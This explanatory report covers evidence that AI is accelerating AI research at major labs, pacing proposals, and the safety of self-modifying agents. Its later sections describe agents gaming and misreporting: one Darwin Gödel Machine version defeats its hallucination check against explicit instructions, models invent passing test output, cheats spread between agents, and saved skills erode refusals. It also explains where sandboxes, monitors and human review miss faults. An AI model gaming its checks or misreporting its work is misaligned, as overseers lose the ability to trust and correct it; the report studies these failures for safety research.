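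In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that this figure could be consistent with only a doubling of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

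Suppose better algorithms and more training compute each provide half of a model's progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for overall progress to double. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. In a simple economic model that gives labour and experiments equal weight, tripling the rate of discovery with the same compute takes nine times the labour (three squared). Cotra estimates that it would take four to nine times the labour, then raises the estimate to about ten because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones.

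The answer changes if Anthropic also had more computing power for experiments. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that faster researchers would give the company a strong incentive to add compute, and that accounting for the added compute cuts AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. In the model Tadepalli uses, progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experiment compute to the power 0.45. Tripling both would make progress three times as fast, but tripling labour alone would make it only 1.8 times as fast. Part of the extra compute might still count as an effect of AI, since the company would have had less use for it without AI.

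The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a different cause in the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Anthropic's scores sped up similarly only in late 2025. The rate of improvement therefore doubled once at each company, and Anthropic's doubling could come from adopting the same training method later. This would fit METR's lower estimate for all developers together. METR gives two other possible reasons for the lower estimate. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or the company may tune its models to benchmarks less than others do.

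The public evidence that progress at Anthropic has sped up is therefore stronger than the evidence that AI is the main cause. The company could learn more by randomly assigning similar research projects to teams with and without its newest agents, then comparing how many useful improvements each team finds with the same computing power. The strongest of the three claims about improvement, that the acceleration feeds on itself, would need further evidence that each new model speeds up research more than the one before.

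### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

In October, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, and it credited Gemini 4 Argon's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The 88% figure does not contradict Anthropic's 90%, because an agent can write nearly all of a change and still need that help.

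Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, gave a different impression in an interview published on 29 November. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), he called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI helping to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Both statements could be true if new ideas are getting harder to find and AI is doing a growing share of the work just to keep progress steady. Things may also have changed since October, or Kavukcuoglu may have used "major" more loosely than is usual in a report. Google would need to publish its index for later models to settle the matter.

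*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of the company's models since GPT-3.5 in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Loss falls as a model gives higher probabilities to the text that comes next. OpenAI measured it on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives a loss of about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If loss is defined in the usual way, the typical probability a model gave to the correct next fragment rose from about 40% to 47%.

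In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, then about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the resources used in training, would suggest a slowdown.

OpenAI may partly have been catching up. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that the company had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of ordinary human research and a large stock of unused computing power all at once. Greg Brockman of OpenAI described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition, which fits this account. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, adds further support by pointing out that loss had hardly changed between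 GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also relays Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, but doubts it.

A sevenfold change in the slope also doesn't mean that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast, because loss leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Capability indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss. METR has suggested, only as a hypothesis, that this is because models differ in how well they use long outputs (Techkoll, 2026, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*).

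### Safety research with and without a score

Agents can also work on making AI safer. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents at Anthropic look for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents worked on small models whose weights anyone can download and reduced all ten behaviours. Their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

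Researchers already knew how to measure each of these failures, so an agent could try a method, check the score and keep whatever worked, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine does with its own code. Each attempt also took little compute because the models were small. It is not yet known whether the same methods work on the largest models, and the experiment did not test whether agents could find a problem that nobody yet knew how to measure.

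Agents did much worse when they had to judge research ideas before anyone had tested them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) gave models 92 pairs of proposals for safety research and asked which was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, while people were estimated to agree 77% of the time. Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026). The newer models scored at about chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

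With so few pairs, a model that guessed at random would score 60% or more about 4% of the time, and the best of several guessing models would do so more often. The original result is weak evidence that the models have any judgement, and the rerun doesn't show that their judgement has got worse. But there is no sign that it has improved as fast as their mathematics. A company can work around this as long as people choose the questions. If agents chose the questions too, they could use a lot of computing power on poor ideas.

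### Company thresholds

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically faster progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary, reaching it requires that the company observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that AI research agents, rather than more compute or other inputs, are plausibly the cause.

In a public report in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that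 they had already crossed the threshold. In an earlier review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued on 6 November that it had already done so. Four days later, an amended securities filing said that the company had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than what it had observed from current models. The policy accepts either basis. A threshold based on expectation can give earlier warning, but it depends on forecasts, which Anthropic has redacted in this case.

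Waiting for a public release would give outsiders even less warning. A company's staff can use a new model for research before anyone else knows it exists, so the model may already be helping to build its successor when outside testing starts.

### Waiting periods and shared limits

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law to slow the use of AI in building new models. A company with a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next. The law would also require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and it would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause.

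If a company finished a much stronger model every six months, a wait of two or three months would keep each one out of research for a third to a half of the time before its successor arrived. The previous model could keep helping in the meantime, so the wait would slow the feedback without stopping it. It would also give evaluators time to look for problems that the new model might pass on to its successors.

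David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that end up serving the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September, and large companies can pay for risk assessments and resident evaluators more easily than small ones. The objection is weaker against the waiting period, which would delay the companies with the strongest models and give their rivals time to catch up. But some of those rivals are abroad, where a US law might not bind them.

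Any such rule also needs a way to decide when a model is "much stronger". Pachocki suggests that companies agree on common limits based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only after they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026) replied by publishing Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and welcomed work on shared measures. However, a limit on loss would give companies a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. They could also find better training methods while the limit was in place, then advance quickly once it rose. Tadepalli favours restricting the computing power available for research, which would slow both human researchers and agents.

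## Agents that raise their scores without doing the task

Reward hacking is more serious in an agent that modifies itself. Because the agent keeps changes that raise its score, it can build a cheat into its own code and pass it on to later versions, whereas an ordinary agent that cheats on a task spoils only that result.

Even without cheating, an agent can get better at its task while getting worse at something the score doesn't measure, such as refusing harmful requests. Experiments have found this in several kinds of agents.

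### A cheat that later versions inherit

Suppose a self-modifying agent adds up unpaid invoices, and a faulty program marks its answers to 100 practice jobs. The starting agent gets 60 right. Version A reads invoices more accurately and gets 66 right. Version B no longer double-checks its totals and gets 55 right, but it makes the marking program accept two-thirds of its wrong answers. Version C, derived from B, gets 50 right and makes the program accept all its wrong answers.

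| Version | Correct answers | Wrong answers accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60 | 0 | 60% |
| A | 66 | 0 | 66% |
| B | 55 | 30 | 85% |
| C | 50 | 50 | 100% |

The score rises from 60% to 100% while the true success rate falls from 60% to 50%. A system that kept only its top scorer would discard A, the only version that improved. The Darwin Gödel Machine's archive offers some protection. Before C exists, the system's rule for choosing parents would pick B 47% of the time and A 41%, so A's branch would probably survive, but the system would still present C as its best agent.

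The cheat also makes real improvements raise the score by less. If a descendant of B gets six more jobs right, its score rises by only two points, because the marking program already accepted two-thirds of B's wrong answers. A descendant of C gets the same score whether it does the jobs better or worse.

### Invented tool results

Zhang and colleagues found that when its input was very long, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the Darwin Gödel Machine sometimes wrote text that looked like a tool's output without running the tool. In one log, it reported that six tests had passed, although it had run none of them. Sakana AI explains that these logs become part of the agent's later input, so the agent then treated its code as having passed.

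The team ran the system for 150 rounds to see whether it could fix this fault by changing its scaffold. Each version attempted three SWE-bench tasks. On each task, it could earn one point for not inventing results and, if it earned that point, up to one more for using real tools throughout. The final score was the average across the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.

One version scored 1.67 without cheating. The earlier versions it was built from had improved the system's records so that the system could detect invented results, then tried several remedies. One remedy was to delete the invented text, which keeps later steps from relying on it even if the model keeps inventing results.

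Another version scored higher, getting a perfect 2.0 after only two changes, but it had defeated the check and left the fault in place. Its instructions explicitly forbade the change it made. The team discovered the cheat because the archive records every change and its parent, so they could read the edits behind the score.

Zhang and colleagues hid the checking code from the agent while it edited itself, because the agent cheated more often when it could see that code. Hiding the code reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. The experiment was a single run on three tasks, which is too little to estimate how often such cheating occurs.

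### Cheating that spreads between agents

Agents that share their work can also learn to cheat from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent had to write a program, but one of the tests it could see contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed that test. The instructions forbade special treatment of the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task properly. An honest agent could therefore submit a correct program that failed the test, or report the problem.

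When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds and let them read the programs their teammates had submitted in the previous round. Software labelled each program "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, even if the agent had cheated. Among agents that saw an accepted program that used a cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

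In the first round, when the shared record was empty and agents had no example to copy, 33% of them cheated. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions saying that programs that passed the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents were given that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and no such sentence.

Many agents still cheated after seeing a cheat that had been rejected. In one experiment, 96% of agents copied an accepted cheat, and 68% still copied it when the record said that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat also cheated. Agents may treat acceptance as permission, but even a rejected cheat shows them how to pass a test that no program can pass without cheating. Vaid suggests testing whether removing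 rejected cheats from the record would stop cheating from spreading.

Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. After a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was not labelled in the record, but 82% cheated if it was marked there as accepted.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each with one planted cheater. Every agent saw the programs of six neighbours, without labels. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On a second programming problem, however, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

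The cheating rate also depended on the model. GPT-5.6 Luna accounted for 16,129 of the agents. Seeing one accepted cheat raised GPT-5.6 Terra's cheating rate from 17% to 58%, but Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in 84 trials where it could see an accepted cheat, and it reported the faulty test every time. Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking may not hold elsewhere.

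The experiments have other limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them. The total counts an agent again in each round, so there were fewer separate agents than it suggests. All the tasks were programming problems with a test that honest work could not pass. Agents might cheat less when they can succeed honestly.

None of these agents modified itself, but one result suggests how long the effect of seeing an accepted cheat might last. When agents that had seen one moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of them cheated again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen no cheat. The gap shrank to 39% against 32% when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, so the tendency to cheat passed only weakly through notes. However, a later version that inherits a cheating program will run it whether or not it would have written one itself. Systems such as Group-Evolving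 Agents, which let versions read each other's changes and results, could also spread a cheat from one branch to another.

### Does safe behaviour weaken?

Several teams have tested whether agents become less safe as they learn from ordinary work. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents save notes from harmless web tasks, then gave them harmful requests. To check whether longer prompts could explain any change in behavior, they also replaced the notes with extra instructions of the same length. The table shows how many harmful requests the agents carried out.

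| Model | No notes | Notes from harmless tasks | Extra instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 51% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17% | 22% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48% | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B | 39% | 51% | 41% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 79% | 68% |

The content of the notes seems to have caused nearly all of the increase. The notes described how to get things done but rarely when to refuse, which pushed the agents towards action. Adding notes about refusals made the agents safer but also made them refuse some harmless requests.

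Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) found a larger effect in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. A coding agent based on a Qwen model at first refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. After three rounds of saving strategies from ordinary programming tasks, it refused 54.4%. Telling the agent to treat the saved strategies as reference material raised the refusal rate only to 66.9%.

An agent can also become unsafe suddenly. In a simulation by the same team, a customer-service agent behaved steadily for dozens of rounds, then granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It concluded that refunds earn good ratings, and its rate of unsafe decisions jumped at round 60. The agent was reward hacking during ordinary use, because the ratings measured customer satisfaction but not the cost of refunds to the business.

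A change that looks harmless can make an agent less safe. Shao and colleagues let a system optimise the order of its steps for programming tasks, and it learned to write three answers and combine them into one. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%, partly because the final step favoured detailed answers, which could be the most harmful. Some versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine made a similar change. Nobody has shown that this made them less safe, but a drop in safety would not have shown up in their programming scores.

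*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could edit their instructions, memory or tools with identical assistants that could not. The self-editing assistants completed 47.2% of the test tasks, compared with 35.7% for the others, but they behaved unsafely in 43.9% of the tasks, while the others never did. That contrast is misleading because the team had searched for tasks on which only the self-editing assistant would behave unsafely. Across all the versions of the tasks the team tried, the self-editing assistants behaved unsafely in 32% and the others in 24%. This comparison is fairer, although the search probably raised both figures.

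Tools caused the most trouble. One assistant wrote a tool that removed sensitive details only if a setting was turned on, when it should have removed them by default. Any later task that called the tool without that setting could leak private information.

Saved skills can also preserve the effects of an attack. In *Practice Makes Unsafe*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave agents a mix of malicious and harmless tasks, erased everything except their saved skills, and then gave the agents only harmless tasks. They tested 21 combinations of agent and learning method, all using the same model. All 21 saved unsafe skills, and 15 caused harm in the later tasks. In one example, a user asks the agent to write a routine that sends private settings to an outside address and to save it as the standard. Much later, someone requests an ordinary set-up, and the agent installs the same routine.

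Learning from experience can also make agents safer. In *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026), a simulated household agent stored lessons about hazards and revised them based on what had worked. After 60 practice episodes, it completed 42.2% of new tasks safely, compared with 17.8% without the memory. Early on, it might turn off a tap before the cup was full, but its lessons improved with practice. This agent learned from feedback about safety, whereas most of the others learned only from feedback about completing the task. A survey, *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), warns against treating greater capability as evidence of safety.

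### What the safeguards catch and miss

Sandboxes limit what an agent can damage. Zhang and colleagues ran every version of the Darwin Gödel Machine in an isolated environment with a time limit and restricted network access. Liu and colleagues gave the Mendel Gödel Machine no network access and did not let it change files on the host computer. Similar isolation would have protected the live databases at Replit and PocketOS. But an agent can still game its score inside a sandbox, as the version that got the perfect 2.0 did. A sandbox also offers no protection once someone connects the finished agent to live systems, so Liu and colleagues call for a new safety review before that happens.

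Developers can also keep the tests and the permission to change them outside the code that the agent edits. In Xu's experiment, the agent was not allowed to change the software that ran commands and recorded its actions. In the evaluations, Xu added the reference answers and grading tests only after the agent had finished. A script then searched the records for signs of cheating, and other agents examined anything it flagged. They confirmed no cheating in the reported evaluations, though these checks could have missed some.

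Held-out tasks reveal changes that help only on the practice tasks. Xu also limited how many lines of code the agent could add in each round, after it collected rules that suited individual tasks in early trials. But held-out tasks don't help if the scoring is faulty or doesn't measure some kind of harm. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, learning raised success on harmless tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and on malicious tasks in 17. At least 11 combinations therefore became both more useful and more dangerous, and they would have passed a test of usefulness alone. To catch this, developers would have to test every new version on a separate set of harmful and privacy-sensitive requests.

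Change logs let people trace a fault and undo it. If a reviewer finds a bad edit in version 12, the log shows every descendant that may have inherited it. But someone has to notice the fault first. Reviewers would suspect a perfect score after two edits, but they might miss a cheat that adds two points in round 60.

Logs are also less informative when an agent changes its weights, because people cannot read weight changes the way they read code edits. Shao and colleagues found that models became less safe as they trained on tasks they had generated themselves, even when the tasks contained nothing harmful. Extra safety training raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level.

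Automatic reviewers can check far more changes than people can. Mao and colleagues built one that examines each skill when an agent saves it and again when the agent uses it in a later task. With one of their agents, it reduced the rate of harm in later tasks from 21.3% to 4.0%. It also removed some useful steps, but a more cautious version reduced harm almost as much with little loss of usefulness.

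Das and colleagues tested a monitor that reads an agent's reasoning before the agent acts. The monitor stopped 56 of 79 harmful outputs and wrongly flagged 11 of 113 safe ones. It caught about 90% of failures that came from edited instructions or memory, but only 55% of those that came from tools, because the reasoning can look normal when the fault is inside the tool. The monitor also needs the model's full reasoning, which some companies hide.

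### Can human review keep up?

People can notice problems that nobody thought to test for, but their time is limited. If a reviewer spent 20 minutes on each of the Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 versions, checking the whole two-week run would take about 27 hours, which one person could manage. Fifty such systems running at once would need about 17 full-time reviewers. The work would also get harder as the code grew, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated self-modification could produce programs too complex for people to understand. Companies already depend on automatic filters to select what people review, as Anthropic does with its agents' transcripts.

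Zhang and colleagues are confident that their experiments were safe, but say that scaled-up versions might not be. They found no harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents and never used them for real software development. They said the work stayed within safe limits because the agents were isolated and the models had limited abilities. The second reason has become much weaker as models have improved.

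They also argue that self-improvement could make agents safer if the score rewarded safety, and Sakana AI calls the early results encouraging. The household agent's results support this idea. The experiment on invented tool results supports it only partly. The same run produced both a partial repair and a version that cheated, so agents can game a safety score like any other.

As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues suggest making part of the system unchangeable and giving it the power to evaluate and stop the rest. That part would need its own evidence of what the agent had done, since it could not rely on the agent's account. Developers could test this safeguard and their human reviewers by planting known bad edits among the real ones and measuring how many get through as the number of changes grows.
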